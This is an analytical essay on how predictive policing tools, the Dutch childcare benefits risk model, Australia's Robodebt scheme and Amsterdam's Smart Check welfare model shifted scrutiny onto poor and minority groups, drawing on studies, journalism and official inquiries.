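To show that real police records misrepresent crime, researchers need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) built one for drug use. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid.

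Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, as in other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

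Critics objected that PredPol doesn't predict drug crime and that people don't always use drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that the study looked at drug crime because an independent survey existed, and that research suggests most drug use happens indoors. The first reply is sound, especially as some departments did use PredPol for drug offences. The second is only partly convincing, because about a third of the recorded incidents were not possession, and dealing need not happen where users live. Still, public dealing would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

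The Oakland study is good evidence that a crime map can come to show where police direct their attention rather than where crime occurs. Because the incidents in the data were drug offences, the study provides no evidence that police would punish lawful conduct. The people at risk from this kind of drift are the neighbours who use no drugs, and the harm to them depends on what officers do on the extra patrols.

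### PredPol's predictions in practice

The Markup's journalists analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had made for 38 US police departments from 2018 to 2021 and left on an unsecured server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households.

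PredPol's software predicted an assault at one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, 3,276 times in 614 days, or about five times a day. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. The company said the department had set up too many shifts and so received repeated predictions.

The company's main defence was that people in the targeted areas reported more crime. The Markup's comparison of predictions with census data can't rule this out, for the same reason that a gap in flags can't prove drift in a benefits system. But more reports needn't mean more crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites government figures showing that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than white and richer ones to report a crime. Some of the concentration could therefore come from residents'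 willingness to call the police, a different problem from a loop driven by patrols.

The 2023 article also tested the predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey. Of 23,631 predictions for places that officers had not visited, fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported. Each prediction named one type of crime in an area about the size of a city block during a single shift, so the low rate alone does not show that the software performed poorly. Judging the software would require comparing its success rate with that of areas picked at random.

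Plainfield officers visited only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said that even those visits were coincidental. The simulations leave out the possibility that officers ignore the predictions, in which case a feedback loop can't form. None of the other 37 departments could point to an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. In the 11 that supplied arrest data, arrests in predicted areas were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one. Because records of how officers responded are scarce, these findings don't prove that the software had no effect, but they are a reason to doubt that the simulated loops describe what happened in most of these places.

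### A randomised trial in Los Angeles

Officers in Los Angeles used such maps in an experiment that allowed a direct test of whether an algorithm changes whom they arrest. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed arrests from the trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham and Mohler are founders of PredPol.

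Each day, officers received a map with 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The source of the map, either the algorithm or a police analyst, was chosen at random, and the officers didn't know which it was. The predictions covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Across the three divisions, officers received the algorithm's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261.

The Black, Latino and white shares of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days, either across the divisions or inside the squares. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly on algorithm days. Arrests inside the squares roughly doubled, but the algorithm's squares also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar under both methods in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% against 14.9%).

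The trial is stronger evidence of what officers do than a simulation is, and it counts against the view that crime prediction always makes arrests more biased. But it compared an algorithm with human analysts, not with an unbiased way of choosing where to patrol. If the analysts were already sending officers to the same communities too often, the algorithm could do the same and look harmless. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests under both methods were biased.

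They also had no data on stops, searches or brief detentions, the contacts most likely to affect people who have done nothing wrong. They think it unlikely that these rose without a rise in arrests. That is reasonable, but only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's roughly 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public are arrests, so officers could make many fruitless stops with little effect on the arrest figures.

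The trial does not necessarily contradict the Oakland study. It used crimes that victims usually report, where the loop should be weakest, while Lum and Isaac used crimes that police mostly have to discover. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information. Similar arrests also do not imply equal patrols. The Markup describes another 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy, but the company did not adopt it.

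### Lists of people in Chicago and Pasco County

Person-based systems can direct police to a particular person who may have broken no law. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac report that McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was one of about 400 people on a "heat list" that an algorithm had produced from arrest data and locations.

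The later version, the Strategic Subject List, scored people's risk of becoming either perpetrators or victims of gun violence. That label covers more than offending, because being likely to get shot is not an offence. A single score for both risks might suit a programme that offers help to everyone on the list, but it is a poor basis for warning someone about their conduct. According to The Markup, the Chicago Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no violent record.

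The research organisation RAND evaluated an early version of the list in 2016. It found that people on the list were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. The extra arrests could mean that the list helped police solve shootings, or that detectives looked first at people whose names they already had. In the second case, if arrests then raise a person's score, the feedback in the urn model also applies to people.

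The clearest record of such attention comes from Pasco County, Florida. McGrory and Bedi (2020) report in *Targeted* that the sheriff's programme singled out almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them minors. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people on the list. A former deputy summarised the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

The programme also used lawful circumstances as signs of future crime. Another article in the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* series quotes a sheriff's office manual that names "low intelligence" and "broken homes" as factors that can predict whether a child will break the law. The office had access to pupils' grades and attendance through the school district. EFF, a digital rights group, says that the scoring system for young people counted times they had been victims of crime.

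Deputies needed no offence to visit a household repeatedly, but some visits led to citations. Reason's *Predictive Policing or Targeted Harassment?* describes families who were cited, or threatened with citations, for missing mailbox numbers and overgrown grass. These were real breaches of local rules, so the citations did not strictly punish lawful conduct. But many households could probably have received one if deputies had visited them as often, and the breaches had nothing to do with the crimes the programme was supposed to prevent.

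Pasco is therefore strong evidence that police acted against people because of lawful traits, but weak evidence that a machine learned to do so. The system for young people awarded points under written criteria, so officials had chosen the traits themselves, as the Dutch student finance agency did. The sheriff's office also chose the deputies' tactics, and could have used the same list to offer tutoring.

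### Stops for unusual journeys

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, which said it had not bought the crime prediction code. Place-based prediction remains in use elsewhere. Amnesty International's UK branch reported in 2025 that about three-quarters of UK police forces had used some kind of predictive system, and *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as a deployed example. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that British forces plan to share far more intelligence and are developing AI tools with the technology company Palantir.

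Some agencies in the United States now look for suspicious patterns in individual behaviour. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, describe a nationwide network of cameras that reads licence plates. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to stop the driver for a minor traffic offence. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, adds that teams at the Department of Homeland Security flag people for stops because of patterns in their financial activity.

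Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border for a business meeting, stayed overnight and drove back. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies stopped him, held him for more than an hour and searched his car, but found nothing. They said they had stopped him for drifting out of his lane. Stanley (2026) reports in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that dashcam footage showed he hadn't, and a Texas jury later sided with Schott. In another case, police found no contraband in a delivery driver's truck but arrested him because he was carrying customers' cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, but his employer spent about $20,000 on legal fees.

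These cases are closer to drift in the strict sense than anything in PredPol's records, because a lawful journey directly triggers the flag and the driver bears the consequences. It is less clear whether a learned model is responsible. The Border Patrol defined its own criteria for suspicious driving, and Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround.

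It is also unknown how often the flags are right. After the fruitless search of Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". One former agent claimed that, once he had learned what to look for, 85% of stops based on these patterns turned up contraband, while a former official elsewhere knew of no successful stop based on licence plate patterns alone. The agency could find out by recording the result of every stop that a flag prompted. Citing a traffic offence for the stop makes this harder, because a search that finds nothing may leave only the record of an ordinary traffic stop.

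## Official inquiries: the Dutch childcare benefits case and Robodebt

Journalists could not determine how the Border Patrol's algorithm defines an odd journey, but official inquiries can demand an agency's files and question its staff, sometimes under oath. In July 2017 the Dutch tax administration told the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to decide whose childcare benefit to check. The authority kept investigating, and in April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that the tax administration's answers had been wrong or incomplete. The authority's 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, sets out this exchange and the internal documents that contradicted the first answer.

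Even an inquiry cannot test what would have happened if an agency had used a different model or none. It also depends on the records the agency kept. The Dutch authority found no records of how the office had trained its model before March 2016, and an employee had deleted the results of searches that sorted applicants by nationality.

### A model trained on earlier checks

The Dutch state reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, from a third of the cost for high earners to 96% for the poorest families. The benefits office, Toeslagen, pays in advance and works out the final amount after the year ends, so a parent whose hours or income change can easily build up a debt. In 2013 the office introduced a "risk classification model" for childcare and rent benefits, partly to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts.

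Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (November 2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. Each month it gave every pending decision a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring new applications and changes as they had time for.

The model was "self-learning" in a limited sense. Staff and data analysts chose the inputs, and training on examples of correct and incorrect applications set the weights and cut-off points. For instance, the model might detect that mistakes were more common when a family lived more than 10 kilometres from its childcare provider. Analysts regularly added new examples and retrained the model, which changed the weights. In a second letter with the same title, sent in December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged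 that the model detected correlations and that nobody established causes beforehand.

The examples were not a fair sample. Some of the first ones came from the forerunner of the tax administration's fraud register. Later ones included claims selected by the model itself and claims from people on a watchlist, whose applications and changes all went to manual review. Choosing examples this way can create a feedback loop. The office also added some randomly chosen claims over the years, which would have weakened the loop, but no published figure shows what share of the examples they made up.

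### Citizenship and low income

One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and "no" raised the score. The ministry says it included this input because a gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and because staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The first reason is about organised fraud and the second about difficulty with forms, but the model had a single score for both.

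The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that using citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office had less intrusive options and could not show that it needed to use citizenship. None of the model's inputs recorded whether a foreign applicant was living in the country lawfully, which is what matters for entitlement.

NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reports that the tax administration acknowledged that income had also affected the score since at least March 2016, with low incomes raising it and high incomes lowering it.

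As retraining gave the model more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, citizenship lost its predictive value, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The gap remained after the removal, even though the detector seemed to have corrected itself. Ministerie van Financiën's 2022 *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* compares the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of 2019 with all the others.

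| | 1,000 highest scores | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

Months after the office had removed citizenship as an input, people without Dutch nationality were still almost five times as common among the highest scores as among the rest. Other inputs could have acted as proxies, such as the age of a person's citizen service number, which the office's privacy assessment described as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. From 2015 to 2019, the median age of this number was 2 years among childcare applicants selected for review and 28 years among all recipients.

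The table can't show which inputs caused the gaps. For example, residents of the largest cities were heavily overrepresented, even though the model had no input for where people lived. Some of the other gaps may reflect legitimate clues. Parents can claim only for hours when they are working or studying, so it is reasonable to check a single parent's claim for 200 hours of care for a child.

The ministry maintains that nobody can now determine how much any one input affected the scores, because the inputs interacted and their weights kept changing. Interaction alone is not a good reason, since the journalists who tested Rotterdam's model measured the effect of individual inputs in a model of 500 interacting trees. But they had a working copy of one version. Repeating their test here would require old versions of the office's model and the data that went into them, and the input values for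 2014 can no longer be retrieved from the archive.

The ministry also infers that changing one characteristic of a selected person would probably not have prevented their selection, because the selected group differed from other recipients on many inputs. This doesn't follow, because a group can differ on ten inputs on average and still include many people whom a single input pushed over the threshold, as bill-paying difficulties did for the hypothetical woman in Rotterdam.

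### From a score to a repayment demand

The official documents describe each step that followed a high score, and an invented example shows how the steps fit together. A single mother earns €15,000 a year and pays €1,000 a month for childcare. The state reimburses 96% of this, so she receives €960 a month and pays the other €40 herself. After nine months she has received €8,640. She then asks for more childcare hours because her employer has given her an extra shift.

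The change produces a new draft decision, which the model scores highly. The office keeps paying the old amount but withholds the increase until someone has reviewed the claim. For a new application, she would have received nothing until then, and the wait sometimes lasted several months.

The employee who reviews the claim sees neither the score nor the reason for it. This limits prejudice, as in Rotterdam, but leaves the reviewer with no particular discrepancy to look for. The reviewer asks the claimant for her childcare contract and proof of her working hours and of having paid her contribution.

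Suppose she sends everything, but one monthly payment of €40 is missing. Until October 2019 the office applied the law strictly, so a small unpaid part of the contribution could invalidate the whole claim. She would lose her future benefit and owe the full €8,640. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that a missing signature on the contract could have the same effect.

Some parents faced far larger demands. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy, quotes Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother whom the tax administration told to repay €125,000. In the quotation, she doesn't say how officials came to examine her claim.

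### How a debt became evidence of intent

A missing signature is almost no evidence of whether a parent meant to deceive anyone, so the office used amounts of money to decide intent. According to Amnesty International, parents whom staff had marked as fraudsters also received the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without any check, if they had to repay more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Staff used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment-plan requests more quickly.

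The mother in the example owes €8,640, which is over the threshold. Suppose a high-earning family has the same childcare bill and makes the same mistake. The state reimburses 33.3% of its costs, so after nine months it owes €2,997, just under the threshold. The presumption of intent therefore applies only to the poorer family, though both did the same thing. This step involved no learning algorithm. The fixed debt threshold had become a proxy for low income because poorer families received more benefit.

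The tax administration refused parents with this label a personal payment plan, which would have reflected what they could afford, and it could force collection even if this left them below the subsistence minimum. In some cases it also refused to take part in a voluntary settlement of their debts. Of 26,054 childcare claims the model had selected, 3,085 (12%) later received the label. For rent benefit the share was under 1%, perhaps because the debts were smaller.

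Officials were also under pressure to recover money. Amnesty International, drawing on the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, reports that the tax administration had to show that its new anti-fraud methods recovered enough to cover their cost. This target gave officials a reason to recover large sums whether or not the parent had been dishonest. Strict rules made this easy, since a parent could have to repay a year of benefit because of one small defect.

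The target could have affected the model as well as the parents. The model was trained on reviewers' decisions, so if a reviewer rejected a claim over a signature, the model could learn to flag similar families. This is an inference from how the system worked, and no inquiry has measured the effect.

### What a "correction" recorded

Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the claims the model selected. This figure comes from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office of what happened to people after selection. A correction did not always mean that a claim had been wrong, so the figure cannot be treated as the model's success rate.

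The office corrected many benefits after it received no complete reply to a request for information. Staff examined 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and the office had then stopped. The office had asked the parent for information in 92 cases and received no complete reply in 88 of them. The law required it to send a reminder before stopping a payment, but it had done so in only 6 of those 88 cases. According to the ministry, the office also sometimes failed to record documents properly and then wrongly corrected the benefits of parents who had sent them.

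As with IRS mail audits, a model trained on these outcomes could learn to find people who struggle with official letters. The Dutch rules made this worse, because even parents who replied could lose their entire benefit over a trivial defect.

The second parliamentary inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, 2024), found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and that its developers had not corrected for bias. The ministry says the office used only inputs with predictive value. Both claims could be true if the inputs predicted reviewers' corrections but were poor guides to who was entitled to the money. The report also criticised officials for treating the risk of a mistake and the risk of fraud as the same thing, when the model was originally meant to find claims likely to contain mistakes.

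### How much of the harm came from the model

The model's share in the harm is unclear. Officials also chose whom to check by following up tips and other fraud signals, running themed checks and reviewing claims above a certain amount. They investigated childcare organisations that they suspected of arranging fraud, and then often examined the claims of all the parents who used them. The ministry first told parliament that these group investigations did not involve the model. It corrected this in April 2022 in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022), saying that a team that helped decide when to start such investigations had received the model's scores.

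The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found discrimination that did not involve a model. In two group investigations, staff responded to a fraud signal by requesting a list of all applicants of a particular nationality.

The 2024 study gives the best evidence on whether selection by the model led to harsher treatment. Employees who had not handled the model's cases compared 1,200 claims it had selected with 1,200 that colleagues had reviewed for other reasons, and two outside professors validated the work. Staff had treated the two groups much the same, although they telephoned the claimant or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. They passed very few files from either group to fraud teams.

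One difference was unfavourable to the model. After a childcare review, staff marked 233 of 600 model-selected claimants for a manual check of every later change, versus 186 of 600 in the comparison group. This mark seldom led to a new request for documents. The comparison for rent benefit was unsuitable because most of those claimants had undergone another check shortly before.

The similarity extends to the number of people whom the state later recognised as victims of the scandal. Excluding a part of the sample made up only of recognised victims, 146 of 500 childcare claimants selected by the model were recognised, compared with 145 of 500 whom the office had selected because their benefit was high. The researchers chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims for each group. The figures therefore suggest that, among reviews with the same outcome, the reason for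 the review made little difference to whether the claimant was later recognised as a victim. They don't show that the two methods harmed equal shares of the people they selected.

The study compares only people who were checked, so it leaves out the model's most direct effect, which was to select people for checks. About 5,000 of the roughly 26,000 childcare reviews concerned people without Dutch nationality. If the office had drawn the same number of reviews at random from all recipients, about 1,000 would have. The model shifted a dangerous procedure towards foreigners, single parents and the poor. To tell whether it also increased the total number of families harmed, we would need to know how many randomly chosen families would have lost their benefit under the same rules.

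The victim counts do not settle the matter either. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 are also recognised victims. The share is small partly because recognition is for parents harmed over childcare benefit, and most of the model's selections were rent claims. Some harm also never appears in official files, and the study does not cover divorce, illness or unpaid rent.

Amnesty International, the model's most prominent critic, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The first parliamentary inquiry heard witnesses under oath and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). According to the Dutch cabinet's later summary (Kabinet), the report's main conclusion was that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law in administering the benefit. The government resigned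 in January 2021.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. Parents can claim this compensation regardless of what led officials to their case. In December 2024 the benefits office had still not decided whether being selected by the model should itself entitle people to a payment. It was also watching how the state compensated people in similar cases, such as DUO's students.

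### Robodebt: an average in place of evidence

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people on a similar scale without a learned model. The Department of Human Services used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, explains that the scheme covered debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

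Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records covered much longer periods, often a year. Robodebt spread the total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. The person truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits.

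| | Actual earnings per fortnight | Earnings reported to the department | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights, working | $2,000 | No claim, so no report | $1,000 |
| Last 13 fortnights, on benefits | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Dividing the annual total of $26,000 by 26 gives $1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. If the benefit was $600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the formula would reduce each payment by $400 and produce a debt of $5,200, although the person owes nothing.

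The formula is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, because their average equals their actual earnings. It produces errors for people whose income varies, such as casual workers, students with summer jobs and anyone who finds or loses a job. People who need benefits for only part of a year often have this kind of income, so the method was least reliable for many of those most likely to be assessed with it.

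A second person might actually have earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits for the last 13 fortnights and falsely reported earning nothing. Their annual total and their reports to the department would be the same as the first person's. No calculation based only on the annual total and the reports could tell the two people apart, but a payslip could.

The first person's annual total and fortnightly reports were both correct, and they did not conflict. A discrepancy appeared only after the department replaced real earnings with an average, which made Robodebt look like a document check that had found two conflicting records.

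The scheme used an annual total to establish a debt, when it might have been fair to use it as a reason to ask for payslips. This shifted the burden of proof. The department no longer had to show that someone had earned money in a particular fortnight, and the person had to show that the average was wrong. That could mean finding payslips from five or more years earlier or contacting an employer that had since closed. People who never saw the letter, or could not find the evidence, could end up with the averaged debt.

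### What the Royal Commission found

The Australian government set up a Royal Commission, its most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022 under the former judge Catherine Holmes. According to Holmes's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government gave the commission more than 958,000 documents, and the commission questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings.

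Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality.

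Robodebt was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, so secrecy about an algorithm was not what kept it going. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the department continued to use it. It also describes evidence to the commission from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

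Published figures for the scheme's size measure different things. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The amount recovered is smaller because many people never paid all that the department demanded. The prime minister's office refers to more than 500,000 victims, evidently using a broader definition.

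A Federal Court case in 2019 established that the scheme was unlawful. That November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action for $1.2 billion and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Some of the debtors may have been overpaid, so the number of cancelled debts, like the number of fines DUO repaid, is not a count of false accusations.

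The Royal Commission's July 2023 final report included a sealed chapter that recommended referring several people for civil or criminal proceedings, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The national anti-corruption commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million to settle a new claim by victims, who relied on evidence that the Royal Commission had uncovered.

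### Learned weights and a fixed formula

Both systems flagged people whose circumstances were lawful but irregular. The Dutch model, which learned from data, gave high risk scores to single parents on low incomes who used a lot of childcare. The Australian system used a fixed formula that produced debts for people who had worked for only part of a year. In both countries, the benefit existed largely for people in those circumstances.

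Some problems were harder to find in the Dutch case because the risk scores came from a learned model. Simple arithmetic shows why Robodebt's income averaging fails for a seasonal worker, but the Dutch finance ministry could not work out how much citizenship had contributed to the scores, even with full access to its own archive. This difference also affected the remedies. The Australian government could cancel all the averaged debts together because one faulty step had produced them, whereas Dutch officials have had to assess whether each parent was a victim.

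A learned model can also improve with new examples, which a fixed formula can't do. The Dutch model's weight on citizenship fell when new examples contradicted it, although proxies may have taken over some of its effect. Robodebt's income averaging would have made the same error about the same seasonal worker for as long as the department used it. The Australian case also suggests that transparency has limits, since tribunals and critics understood the error and the scheme still ran for years.

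The Dutch classifier affected which families were reviewed. If the office had replaced it with a lottery and changed nothing else, foreigners and single parents would have faced fewer reviews. The families selected would still have lost a year's benefit over a €40 payment, and those who owed more than €3,000 could still have been presumed dishonest. If the Australian department had used a learned model to choose whose payslips to request, and had raised a debt only when the payslips proved one, the seasonal worker who reported truthfully would have owed nothing. This would have been true even with a biased model, though some groups would have received more than their share of letters.

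The Dutch classifier directed reviews at people because of lawful traits, and its designers are to blame for giving it citizenship as an input. The harm a review could do to a family was mostly the fault of legislators, managers and courts, who had allowed a trivial defect to cancel an entire claim. A better classifier would not have changed that rule.

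## A field trial in Amsterdam and the dispute over remedies

In 2019, the year the childcare benefits scandal became public, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. The city consulted outside experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias, and tried it on live applications before deciding whether to adopt it. This is the best-documented attempt to fix earlier detectors' problems. When journalists requested the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back the totals.

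### Aims, inputs and label

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the enforcement department. Investigators there may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) cites figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them ending in rejection, and less bias. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

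The model was an explainable boosting machine, which scores each input separately and adds the results, so staff can see what raised an application's score. Its 15 inputs included whether the applicant had claimed welfare before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses they had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement.

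The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This label is even broader than Rotterdam's, because an application can deserve a closer look even if the applicant has broken no rule. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The training cases were also unrepresentative, since more than 50% had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary screening.

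The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to end the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

### Two measures that disagree about who was wronged

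Lighthouse Reports published the first model's error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The table converts these rates into counts per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, investigation-worthy | 354 | 209 |
| Flag, not investigation-worthy | 177 | 137 |
| No flag, investigation-worthy | 243 | 261 |
| No flag, not investigation-worthy | 226 | 393 |

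The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by false positive rate and Dutch applicants worse by false discovery rate. It flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications needed no investigation, compared with 25.86% of the Dutch ones. But 39.60% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.33% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

The measures disagree largely because the base rates differ. In these data, about 60% of non-Dutch applications and 47% of Dutch ones deserved investigation. Suppose that, in both groups, a model flagged 50% of the applications that deserved investigation and 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would make 300 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, a false discovery rate of 29%. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would make 235 correct flags and 159 wrong ones, a rate of 40%.

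The general relationship is:

wrong flags / correct flags = (false positive rate / detection rate) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

The detection rate is the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags. When two groups have different base rates, no useful model can give them the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and detection rate, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. For example, to give both groups a false positive rate of 30% and a false discovery rate of 35%, the city would have to detect 63% of the Dutch applications that deserved investigation but only 37% of the non-Dutch ones.

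The city instead chose to measure wrong flags as a share of everyone in each group, which came to 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch applicants. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought that the false discovery rate measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. But if the model had wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 in both groups, it would have passed the city's test even though a non-Dutch applicant whose application needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

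All these measures are reliable only if the labels are correct. If officials had wrongly labelled some migrants' applications as worth investigating, the model's flags on those applications would count as successes. Like any comparison of error rates between groups, the measures also can't detect drift.

### How the city reweighted the data

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

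The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. The model therefore had not simply copied the bias in their screening, although it could have learned a different bias from the investigations that followed.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. The table shows the method with invented numbers.

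| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 450 | 1.17 | 525 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 550 | 0.86 | 475 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.88 | 525 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.19 | 475 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. After weighting, the share is 52.5% in both groups. Nationality by itself then no longer predicts the label, so features that merely indicate nationality are less useful to a learning algorithm.

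Reweighting changes no labels or inputs, and it works the same way whatever caused the original gap. If investigators had been too suspicious of migrants, reweighting would compensate for their mistake. If migrants' applications really did contain more errors, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, it would make the model ignore a real difference. The city could have good reasons to want that, but the training data can't show which explanation is correct.

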